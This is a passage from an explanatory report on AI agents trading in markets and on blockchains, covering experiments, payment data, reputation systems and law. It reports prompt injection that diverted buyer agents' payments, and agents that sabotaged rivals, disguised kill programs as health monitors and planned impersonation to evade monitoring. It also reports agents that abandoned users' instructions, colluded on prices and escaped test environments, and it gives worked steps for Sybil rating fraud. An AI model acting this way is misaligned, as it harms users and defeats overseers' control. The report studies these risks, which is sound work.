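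Some businesses used ordinary sales tricks, such as invented awards or false claims of popularity. Others used prompt injection, which hides instructions to the buyer's agent inside a seller's message. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were so vulnerable to prompt injection that they sent all their payments to the manipulative business. A seller may therefore not need a better product or a lower price if it can find buyers whose agents follow injected instructions. The tested models are old as of late 2026, and the result does not show how current ones would fare against newer attacks.

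### The first offer and the better negotiator

All the models in *Magentic Marketplace* also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering better quality.

This gives sellers a reason to race even though, unlike on the London Stock Exchange, no market rule rewards speed. An agent choosing a restaurant for a customer could easily wait for three offers and compare them in random order if its developer told it to. If developers don't, restaurants could end up paying for faster software and raising their prices. The researchers also found that more choice did not reliably help customers. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

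A person with a weaker agent may pay more than a neighbour with a better one. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *The Automated but Risky Game* by having language-model agents bargain over consumer goods, one for the buyer and one for the seller. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Different models got significantly different prices for the people they represented. Some agents also made mistakes, such as spending more than the buyer's budget or selling below cost.

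People who haggle for themselves differ in skill too, but they usually know whether they are good at it. Someone who delegates the haggling to an AI agent sees only the final price and may never learn that another model would have negotiated a lower one. Anthropic's Project Deal examines the same question in a trial with real goods.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Agents can harm one another without deceiving anyone. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. They had no way to coordinate, so each wrote a program that requested a slot about 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

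Bots that send speculative trades to layer-2 networks such as Base behave similarly. In the lottery model of those races, the number of attempts rises without limit as the cost of each attempt approaches zero. Anthropic mentions no charge for a request, so the large number of requests is roughly what the lottery model predicts. A small fee might have reduced that number, as Base's minimum fee seems to have reduced speculative trades at first. Anthropic instead suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using the system, but cautions that the result would depend on the agents' instructions and the AI model's tendency to cooperate.

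With blockchain spam, a person usually decides that a trading bot should send thousands of attempts, but here the agents wrote their polling programs themselves, and the congestion could arise without anyone intending it. Anthropic published figures for only one run, so it is unclear how often the flooding was this severe.

Such pile-ups are more likely when agents are copies of one model, because they behave similarly. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents began building a game together and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players both do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat, the agents settled on one strategy and all cheated in the same round. If thousands of customers used the same shopping agent, it might send them all to the same seller at once.

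### Three agents with incompatible orders

The most hostile behaviour Anthropic found was in a shared software project, not a market. In each four-hour run, Anthropic put three copies of a model on separate computers and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a fourth computer, and only one version could be used. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use.

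All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that ran in an endless loop, finding and killing a rival's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its version, written in the language Rust, identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its kill program as a system health monitor.

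Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted the endings into four groups. An agent could win by force, for instance by locking the others out. All but one could give up. All three could agree to a truce, or the conflict could go on until time ran out. The outcomes differed greatly between models:

- Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours.
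- Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours.
- Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, or about 118 of 120.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic concludes that models do not simply get better at settling such conflicts as they become more capable, since its most capable models could also take forceful action faster.

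In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but those users had not agreed to the contest.

Traders in a market have fewer opportunities for this kind of sabotage. The three agents in the experiment could all change the same computer, whereas a trader on a blockchain has no general power to disable a rival's account. To do comparable damage, it would have to find a flaw in the rival's contract or bait the rival into a bad trade, as the attackers of sandwich bots did. In both the experiment and those attacks, the parties had conflicting goals and nobody to appeal to. But bots in an open market have less reason than the three agents to settle their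 conflicts, because they have no project to finish together.

### Agents that know they are in a simulation

The agents in the Arena had orders to make money and often knew that no real customer would suffer, which is the main objection to the results. The prompt makes an agent's year-end bank balance the only measure of its success. Fable 5 reasoned in one case that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices by message. Models that act dishonestly in this simulation might not do so with real customers.

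According to Inc. Russia, Petersson replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that current models reliably can. A model that mistook a real market for a test might behave there as it does in the Arena. Andon Labs concedes that the models knew about the simulation, and that its runs reveal individual behaviours better than they rank models by trustworthiness.

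Awareness could also bias the results the other way, making models look better behaved than they are. Opus 4.8 declined to join one cartel because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks the model generally acted more to avoid a penalty built into the simulation than to avoid doing wrong. In a market with no penalties, such a model might collude more often than it did in the test.

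The instruction to maximise profit does not explain the results by itself. In June, GPT-5.5 faced the same incentives as Fable 5 but joined no cartels. Opus 5 had colluded in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times. The instruction is also realistic, since people who run trading bots give them much the same goal. A different prompt might still help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of how AI systems manage other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

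Anthropic's software experiment offers some evidence from a setting that looked more like ordinary work. During one conflict, a Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and then asked whether an endless fight would be worse. The agent was at least considering that the others might be real, and it still treated locking them out as an option. A more direct test would run the same market twice, once with obvious signs of a simulation and once with none, and compare how often the agents lied or colluded.

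## AI agents tested on recorded trades and with real money

A few researchers and companies have now tested language-model agents against real prices, and with money and goods that people care about. Simulated markets cannot show how agents would do in either case.

### Language models that write trading bots

The cheapest test is a replay, in which researchers run a strategy on recorded blocks and calculate what it would have earned. Wen and colleagues used replays to test EVAGE, the system described earlier in which language-model agents write extraction bots offline. The bots are fast enough for live trading on Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds. Even the slowest bot planned nine out of ten of its trades within 0.66 seconds.

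EVAGE has four agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One coordinates the other three, each of which writes one part of the bot. When a test trade fails, the coordinator sends the error back to the agent that wrote the faulty code. The work ends only when at least one past trade makes a profit on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The simulator records the profit itself, so the agents cannot make it up.

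The researchers first gave the agents technical papers on six known strategies, and human experts checked the resulting code. The agents then produced five variants of their own. Wen and colleagues replayed the bots on more than 1.5 million blocks from each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, recorded between February and August 2025. On Ethereum, the original strategies and their variants earned:

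| Strategy | Original (ETH) | Variant (ETH) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in the opposite direction just after a large trade | 4,814 | 39,650 | 8.24 |
| Add funds to a pool just before a trade, collect its fees and withdraw | 49,986 | 51,068 | 1.02 |
| The same, around several trades | 3,247 | 24,797 | 7.64 |
| Sandwich several victims at once | 912 | 14,560 | 15.97 |
| Sandwich one victim and also add funds to the pool | 906 | 2,183 | 2.41 |

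Each variant keeps the original strategy's steps and uses an existing method to search more widely for the most profitable trade size. In one replayed case, a trader had just sold 369 ETH to a pool, which pushed down the price. The original strategy bought ETH with 238,000 USDC and made 9.8 ETH. The variant spent 1.9 million USDC and made 71.3 ETH, or about $205,000.

The search works well only if profit rises to a single peak and then falls as the trade gets bigger. Profit follows this pattern for sandwich attacks in simple pools, where the multi-victim variant earned almost 22 times as much as the original. In pools that keep their reserves in separate price ranges, profit can have several peaks. The agents did not identify the need for a different method there, and the same variant earned no more than the original.

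Some of the ratios also compare unequal samples. In simple pools, the variant that adds funds around a single trade earned 5.4 times as much as the original, but it had 5.8 times as many candidate trades. Better sizing may therefore explain little of that gain.

The low cost may matter more than the profits. The models cost less than $60 to run, and adapting a known strategy to BNB Smart Chain took at most 2.4 hours. Splitting the work among several agents seems to have helped. Across 10,000 blocks on that chain, EVAGE's bots made 31.2 BNB, the chain's own currency, while bots written by a single agent given the same task made 3.8 BNB.

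### Why replayed profits are too high

Wen and colleagues call their revenue figures upper bounds because the replay assumes that the bot has unlimited money and no rivals. If ten searchers had used EVAGE to write the same bot, each replay would have shown the full $205,000 profit from the trade above. In the live market, only one searcher could have won the trade, and only by outbidding the other nine. A winner that paid 90 per cent of the profit to the builder would have kept about $20,000.

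The trades also often need an unrealistic amount of money. Among those that added funds to a pool, the most profitable ones (at least 10 ETH each) needed 4,259 ETH on average, or more than $12 million at the price in the example above.

A recorded market also cannot react to a bot's trades. Wen and colleagues replayed each trade independently, but a bot that moves a pool's price changes the next opportunity in that pool. Other traders would also change their behaviour, as they did after Daian and colleagues' 2017 report on arbitrage.

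A replay is better evidence that a program works than that the person running it would make money. It shows that a trade would have executed under the exchange's real rules, which is a demanding test for a program that no person wrote.

Wen and colleagues hope cheap bots will help small searchers compete with the few firms that dominate extraction. But if more searchers find the same opportunities, most of the gain could go to builders and validators, as the auction theory described earlier predicts.

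Language-model agents can also search for flaws in smart contracts. Wen and colleagues describe a system called A1, which writes attack code, runs it and revises it based on the result. Thieves and defenders can use the same tools, but thieves can earn more from them. Suppose checking a contract costs $3 and one contract in a thousand has a usable flaw, so finding a flaw costs $3,000 on average. A thief who takes everything breaks even if each flawed contract holds $3,000, while a defender paid a 10 per cent bounty needs each to hold $30,000. Cheaper models lower both amounts, but the defender's remains ten times the thief's.

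### An office market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which language-model agents traded people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers on the company's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

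Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one version was real, and participants did not learn which one until the end.

The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

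The real version used only Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent. The price comparison depends on deals that employees never carried out. It also covers only deals the agents completed, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have looked better because it found better opportunities.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real preference.

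Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had started by asking for about $26 more. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was small enough to be due to chance.

The agents also made mistakes that a short conversation with their owners would have prevented. One bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had. Another told a colleague's agent that it had been busy moving into a new home.

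This market was far from open. Anthropic chose the participants, ran the channel, promised that the real deals would go ahead and settled the balances with gift cards. Buyers and sellers were colleagues who would see each other again, so nobody could take the goods and disappear. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The trial shows that agents can find and agree deals for people when cheating is difficult, but not what they do when it is easy.

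### Live trading contests

Other trials use real financial markets. In the Alpha Arena contest, language models trade with real money on the blockchain Hyperliquid. The contest had $42,400 under management at the end of November 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026).

Short contests are a poor way to measure skill, because luck has a large effect on crypto returns. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, put the volatility of ether at about 3.7 per cent a day, which is equivalent to about 20 per cent over 30 days (3.7 multiplied by the square root of 30). An account invested entirely in ether could therefore easily gain or lose a fifth of its value in a month by chance.

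If an agent's decisions raised such an account's monthly return by 5 percentage points, distinguishing that from luck at the usual statistical threshold would take more than five years of monthly results. Comparing the agent with someone who held ether would reduce the time needed, but only to the extent that the two accounts rise and fall together. Running several copies of a model would help less than it appears to if the copies make similar trades.

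Academic tests have mostly been discouraging. Yu and colleagues cite one in which most language-model agents did no better over four months than holding shares from the Dow Jones index. Another, covering American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, found that general intelligence did not translate into trading ability. A third found that profits depended more on an agent's tools, memory and division of work than on which model it used.

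### Investment agents that may not trade

Many crypto projects advertise AI agents that invest money. Yu and colleagues surveyed more than 1,900 AI-branded projects and examined ten investment agents in detail. Only three, including Alpha Arena, actively traded pooled money, and even for these the researchers could not confirm from the public ledger that the software acted without a person signing each trade.

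The team behind ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building AI agents, told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. More than 17,000 agents had launched on a rival platform, Virtuals, by September 2025, but its team said that few had advanced trading abilities, so the number launched is a bad measure of how many trade.

People who bought these projects' tokens mostly lost money. Yu and colleagues followed 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 projects on Solana. By February 2026 the wallets had lost $191.7 million in total, while the projects' own investments had gained $34.3 million, some of it unrealised. About 62 per cent of the wallets lost money, and the top 1 per cent of profitable wallets took 81 per cent of all gains.

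Most of these losses came from token buyers' bets on a project's popularity, not from agents' bad trades. The tokens fell by an average of 93 per cent from their peaks. The token for Axelrod, an agent on Base, was once worth $22.7 million in total, although the agent's wallet never held more than about $2,200.

The researchers all work at crypto investment or technology companies, so their employers had little to gain from these findings. But the researchers chose the ten agents for variety and size, so the results may not be typical of the other projects.

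### Who made 140 million payments

Small payments seem to be much stronger evidence that language-model agents are active. Ye and colleagues write that AI agents had made more than 140 million blockchain payments by early 2026, worth $43 million in total, or about 31 cents each. They give no source, but the figures are close to published counts for a payment system called x402.

Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched the x402 payment protocol in May 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026). When a program requests paid data or computing from a website, the website returns a price. The program signs a payment, usually in USDC, and a go-between called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

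Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million of these payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found about 91.5 million on Base and 28.2 million on Solana over an overlapping period that began in May 2025. The reported number of payments is therefore plausible, but many were not real purchases.

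To find out how many were, Ling and colleagues traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it next:

| What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed within a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Linked wallets paid one another, but some money left the group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| No link between payer and recipient | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

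Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. An operator known as lnpay gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 per cent of the money to whoever had funded the wallets.

Padding the count this way costs the operator almost nothing because the facilitator pays the fee. The fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

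Some payments between linked wallets may still reflect real business. A company that manages wallets for many customers, for example, might fund them all from one account, which would look much the same on the ledger. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range. At most $20.3 million, less than half of the total, went towards genuine purchases. The low end is $187,861, or about $670 a day, and counts only payments that demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue from a payer with no known link to that service.

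The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these belonged to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Commercial estimates of fake activity vary widely. The data company Artemis classified about 64 per cent of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm. Another Four Pillars article says the share had fallen from about 90 per cent to the twenties. Artemis keeps its detection rules secret to stop cheats from evading them, so outsiders cannot check its results. Visa's *Agentic Payments* uses Artemis data with the suspected fake transactions removed.

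A genuine x402 payment may not involve a language model, since an ordinary script can also request data and pay for it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment also looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of the same type. Ling and colleagues narrowed their count by including only known facilitators, but no published count establishes what share of blockchain activity comes from language-model agents.

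### Are predictable agents easy prey?

An agent that always trades at the same time and in the same way could be an easy target. BlockEden.xyz's *The $50M Quarterly Tax No One Is Measuring* estimates the losses at more than $50 million a quarter. BlockEden.xyz sells the blockchain connections that trading agents use, and its article recommends choosing a provider that protects those agents.

The $50 million figure is unsupported. BlockEden.xyz did not base it on observed attacks, but assumed that agents lose 2 to 4 per cent of the value of their trades and applied that rate to an estimate of agent trading that it does not give. To lose $50 million at those rates, agents would have to trade between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion a quarter. The sandwich profits that Heimbach and colleagues measured on Solana average about $32 million a quarter, and those came from every kind of trader.

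The danger is real, since a bot exploited three regular buyers on Base. But those buyers followed a simple routine, and a language-model agent may be harder to predict unless its developer has it trade on a schedule.

Ye and colleagues model an agent that follows a fixed rule and conclude that an attacker who watches it long enough can learn the rule exactly. Agents that move tokens between blockchains are especially exposed, because the transfer takes about four minutes on average and attackers can see it from the start. Keeping money on both blockchains cuts the delay to about nine seconds.

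An agent can also protect itself by varying the time and size of its trades. The model suggests that small variations are cheap. If x* is the best trade size and the agent adds random variation with standard deviation s, the share of the trade's risk-adjusted gain that it gives up, before fixed costs, is

(s / x*)²

In the model, varying the size by 20 per cent reduces the gain by 4 per cent, and varying it by 50 per cent reduces the gain by 25 per cent. In the researchers' simulations, moderate randomness reduced exposure to attacks by more than half with a modest loss of profit. Real attackers may be harder to confuse than simulated ones because they could adjust their methods. Neither the model nor the simulations measures what deployed agents have actually lost.

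### Who can switch an agent off

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey by 25 researchers linked to the academic group IC3, argues that a crypto wallet does not make an AI agent independent, because somebody still controls the servers that run the model and can shut them down. Some promoters claim otherwise because an agent with a wallet can earn money and pay its own bills. The wallet does let the agent spend without asking for approval, but according to the survey, programs already use conventional financial services in much the same way.

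An agent that nobody could shut down would need to run its model on computers that no one person controls, and to earn enough to pay for them. The trading results so far give little reason to think that an agent could earn that much by investing, though it might do so by selling a service or by stealing. Crypto Valley Journal mentions an IC3 project called Self-Sovereign Agent, which is studying when an agent has good reason to hold a crypto wallet.

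In an open market, an off switch may not help the people an agent harms. They may not know who operates the agent, and an operator who profits from the harm has no reason to use the switch. The IC3 survey also warns that trading agents could collude or gain unfair advantages through strategies that outsiders cannot inspect, according to an announcement by the University of Bern (2026).

Agents can also act outside the limits that their developers set. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments in the weeks before October 2026. On 19 and 20 September, AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax, according to the research lab Transluce. All of the trades failed, but Ang does not explain why, so the incident does not show how well an exchange's defences work.

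Far more people may first use a trading agent through a company that knows who they are. Ang reports that more than 150,000 customers of the US broker Robinhood had opened accounts for AI agents by late September 2026. This number does not show how much the agents trade or whether they make money. Robinhood can suspend an account, which nobody can do to a wallet on a public blockchain.

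## What can stand in for a central enforcer

Developers, researchers and payment companies have proposed several substitutes for a central enforcer. Each does part of an enforcer's job, and companies have deployed a few.

### Identity tied to an accountable person

An identity system links each agent to a person or company whose identity somebody has checked. It is meant to stop cheats from returning under a new name and to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many parties.

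Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to the public and counted only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, and the site could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person. Moltbook was not a market, but a market that treated each agent as a separate participant could similarly overcount its independent participants.

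The database also exposed 1.5 million login tokens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with an agent's valid token could act as that agent, so a verified identity is only as reliable as the protection of its credentials.

In October 2026 the identity company Proof launched x401, a protocol that lets a website ask an agent to prove whom it acts for. The customer approves the exact terms of a purchase on their own device. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the signature on that approval becomes invalid, according to the company's announcement (PYMNTS, *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*). Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its marketplace a few weeks earlier. Merchants have a commercial reason to want an alternative to blocking, since 10 million people in the US downloaded Muse in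 40 days (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*).

A cheat can get round identity checks by stealing a verified identity or paying others to lend theirs. The checks also cover only agents whose owners take part. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no reason to vouch for anybody else's, so agents that people run on their own computers have no obvious issuer. Withdrawing a credential is difficult because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

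### Reputation scores and how to fake them

A reputation system lets an agent check how a stranger has treated others. It is meant to deter cheating by driving away a cheater's future customers. The best-known system for agents on blockchains is ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It sets up three public registries for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work.

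A seller can defeat a simple average of ratings by inventing identities. Suppose ten customers each rate a seller's agent 60 out of 100, and buyers' agents deal only with sellers that average at least 90. The seller creates 30 addresses and uses each one to rate its agent 100. The 40 ratings now total 3,600 points, an average of 90, so the buyers' agents will deal with the seller.

In general, if an agent has n ratings with average m, the number of top ratings (M) it needs to reach a target t is

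k = n(t − m) / (M − t)

rounded up to a whole number. In the example this is 10 × 30 / 10, or 30. The fee for posting a rating on the Base network is about a quarter of a cent, so the whole campaign costs about 8 cents, plus the small cost of funding the addresses. The seller could also attack a competitor. If a rival has ten ratings of 95, nine ratings of zero pull its average down to 50.

ERC-8004 makes this even easier because it sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. A single rating of 390 would lift the seller in the example to 90. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new address.

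*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured how people used the standard up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

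The researchers flagged reviewers whose addresses had received their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests that reviewers are connected but doesn't prove it, because unrelated people can also get their first funds from one place, such as an exchange. The largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

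Little money depended on these scores. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, and the study did not establish that anyone lost money by trusting a false score. But 70 cents is about 259 times the cost of the single rating that would usually raise an agent's score above 90.

The study recommends using the median rating instead of the average, so that one extreme value cannot decide the score. The seller in the example could still raise the median from 60 to 100 with only 11 ratings of 100, so the study also recommends limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a source of funds.

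Another recommendation is to require proof of a real transaction. At least 98.7 per cent of feedback on each network came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. But operators already send x402 payments between their own wallets and get the money back, so they could fake this proof too. A dishonest reviewer would have to tie up some money but would lose little of it.

Reid and colleagues write that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise what agents report about one another. A reputation system would have to reward people for reporting bad experiences as well as resist Sybil attacks. As of August 2026, the researchers knew of none in use that did both.

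### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

A deposit gives a trader something to lose even if nobody knows who it is. The trader locks money in a smart contract, which takes the money away if the trader breaks a stated rule. Suppose cheating brings in a gain G, which the cheat keeps, and the cheat loses a deposit D with probability p. Cheating does not pay if

pD ≥ G

To deter a trader who could gain $100 by cheating and would be caught half the time, a market must require a deposit of at least $200 that the trader forfeits if caught. Ethereum's penalty for validators fell far short of this standard in the $25 million exploit of April 2023, when the validator responsible lost only about 1 ETH.

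ERC-8004's third registry is meant to record checks backed by deposits, in which other parties re-run an agent's job, as well as cryptographic proofs, according to the text of the standard on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site. Nobody had deployed this registry on the three main networks by mid-May 2026. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on a developers' forum, the builders of a project called AgentChain say they already run such a scheme on Base:

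1. The client places the payment in escrow.
2. The worker locks a deposit and returns the result.
3. For a limited time, anyone may dispute the result.
4. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly narrow down where their calculations first differ, until a single step remains.
5. The contract checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

If each round cuts the disputed part to an eighth of its length, 11 rounds are enough for a job of 4 billion steps. The contract can therefore settle the dispute without repeating the whole job, which would be far too expensive on a blockchain.

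This works only if the job has one correct answer. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a mismatch may not mean anyone cheated. A contract also cannot calculate whether a logo is any good or whether two sellers colluded. An honest newcomer with a good service but little money may be unable to afford a deposit.

### Escrow and delayed settlement

Escrow is meant to stop a trader from taking the money and delivering nothing. A smart contract holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. If the two are swapping tokens, the contract can make both transfers at once, as blockchain exchanges already do, so neither side can default.

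Somebody has to confirm that a market report or a parcel was delivered. If the buyer does this, a dishonest buyer can keep the report and refuse to release the money. If the contract instead pays automatically after a week, a dishonest seller can send an empty file and hope the buyer's agent doesn't complain in time.

Delays give owners a chance to catch their own agents' mistakes. For marketplaces with shared rules, Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period and a step in which both agents confirm the terms before they commit. They also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, which would slow chain reactions such as thousands of shopping agents switching to the same energy supplier at once.

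Bots can abuse a cooling-off period in fast-moving markets. Suppose a buyer can cancel a $10,000 purchase of ether within a day. A bot would keep the ether if the price rose and cancel if it fell. If daily volatility is 3.7 per cent, the figure Ye and colleagues used, and price changes follow a bell curve, the right to cancel is worth about $150 to the buyer, at the seller's expense. Cooling-off periods therefore suit goods and services better than volatile assets.

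### Limits that owners set, and the payment standards that carry them

Owners can restrict their own agents without anyone else's cooperation. Reid and colleagues recommend capping an agent's total spending and how often it acts, and setting a policy on which strangers it may deal with and for how much. Many people can enforce such limits with a programmable wallet, a smart contract that rejects any payment request from the agent that breaks the owner's rules. Algithami describes this as separating the power to approve a payment from ownership of the key.

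A limit on each payment does not cap an agent's total losses. Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026, but their spending controls apply to each payment and not to a series of payments, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026). With a $10 limit, an agent tricked into making 500 payments could lose $5,000. At the time of the announcement, users could only reserve wallet names, and some were already complaining that others had taken names they had no right to.

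These wallets use the x402 payment protocol. Version 2 came out in December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*. In July 2026 the protocol moved to a new foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google (Linux Foundation, 2026). The analytics firm Chainalysis found that more than 87 per cent of x402 payments on Base were for 10 cents or less, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026).

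Mastercard's system, Agent Pay for Machines, was still a pilot in October 2026. In one demonstration, a marketing agency approved a budget and its agent made nine payments to two suppliers. The suppliers checked a signed voucher before delivering, and sellers can redeem such vouchers later in batches, according to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026).

Spending limits mainly protect an agent's owner. They would not have stopped the sandwich bots on Solana, whose owners wanted them to trade as much as possible.

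### Law after the fact

Identifying a trader is not enough for a court to punish it, because the conduct must also break a law.

MiCA, the EU's crypto law, bans insider dealing and market manipulation in crypto-assets that trade on a platform. The bans apply to anybody, not just licensed companies. The insider-dealing ban is hard to apply to a bot that reads the public mempool. It applies more easily if a company that executes customers' orders passes them to a sandwich bot, because MiCA treats a customer's pending order as inside information when that company holds it. Market manipulation includes trades that push a price to an artificial level, and a sandwich attack arguably does this for a few seconds.

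US prosecutors have relied on general laws against fraud and manipulation. As the Peraire-Bueno case showed, a fraud charge requires a false statement or something equivalent. An ordinary sandwich attack may not include one, because the bot's owner buys and sells at prices the pool offers to everyone.

Liability under competition law depends on whether rivals coordinated. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Using software to coordinate is no defence. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the US after agreeing prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement.

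The simulated sellers in Anthropic's experiment, which agreed on minimum prices by message, would pose a similar problem in a real market. A court would still have to decide whether to treat an agent's messages as its owner's acts, especially if the owner had asked only for profit. Agents that keep prices high just by watching one another probably fall outside both laws, even though customers may pay the same inflated prices.

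### The Mango Markets case

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the token of the blockchain trading platform Mango Markets. He then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million in crypto from the platform's users. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025, which US courts rarely do, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025).

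The judge overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the government had not shown a sufficient link to New York, according to the law firm WeirFoulds. The judge therefore did not rule that such manipulation was legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that the court assessed Eisenberg's trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's own software allowed.

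The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he had made no false statement. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that pressing its "borrow" button included a promise to repay. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that the platform had also valued the collateral itself.

Prosecutors appealed. In a December 2025 brief, they argued that the word "borrow" plainly implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also compared Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans, and noted that people controlled the platform and paused it after the theft. The user guide is the stronger point, because it shows what Mango told its users.

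### Agents with no known owner

When an agent causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. Reid and colleagues point out that there may be nobody if someone set up the agent to act for itself, or if it has outlived its owner or lost its connection to them. They leave it to lawmakers to decide whether such an agent could itself be a legal person, able to owe money and be sued.

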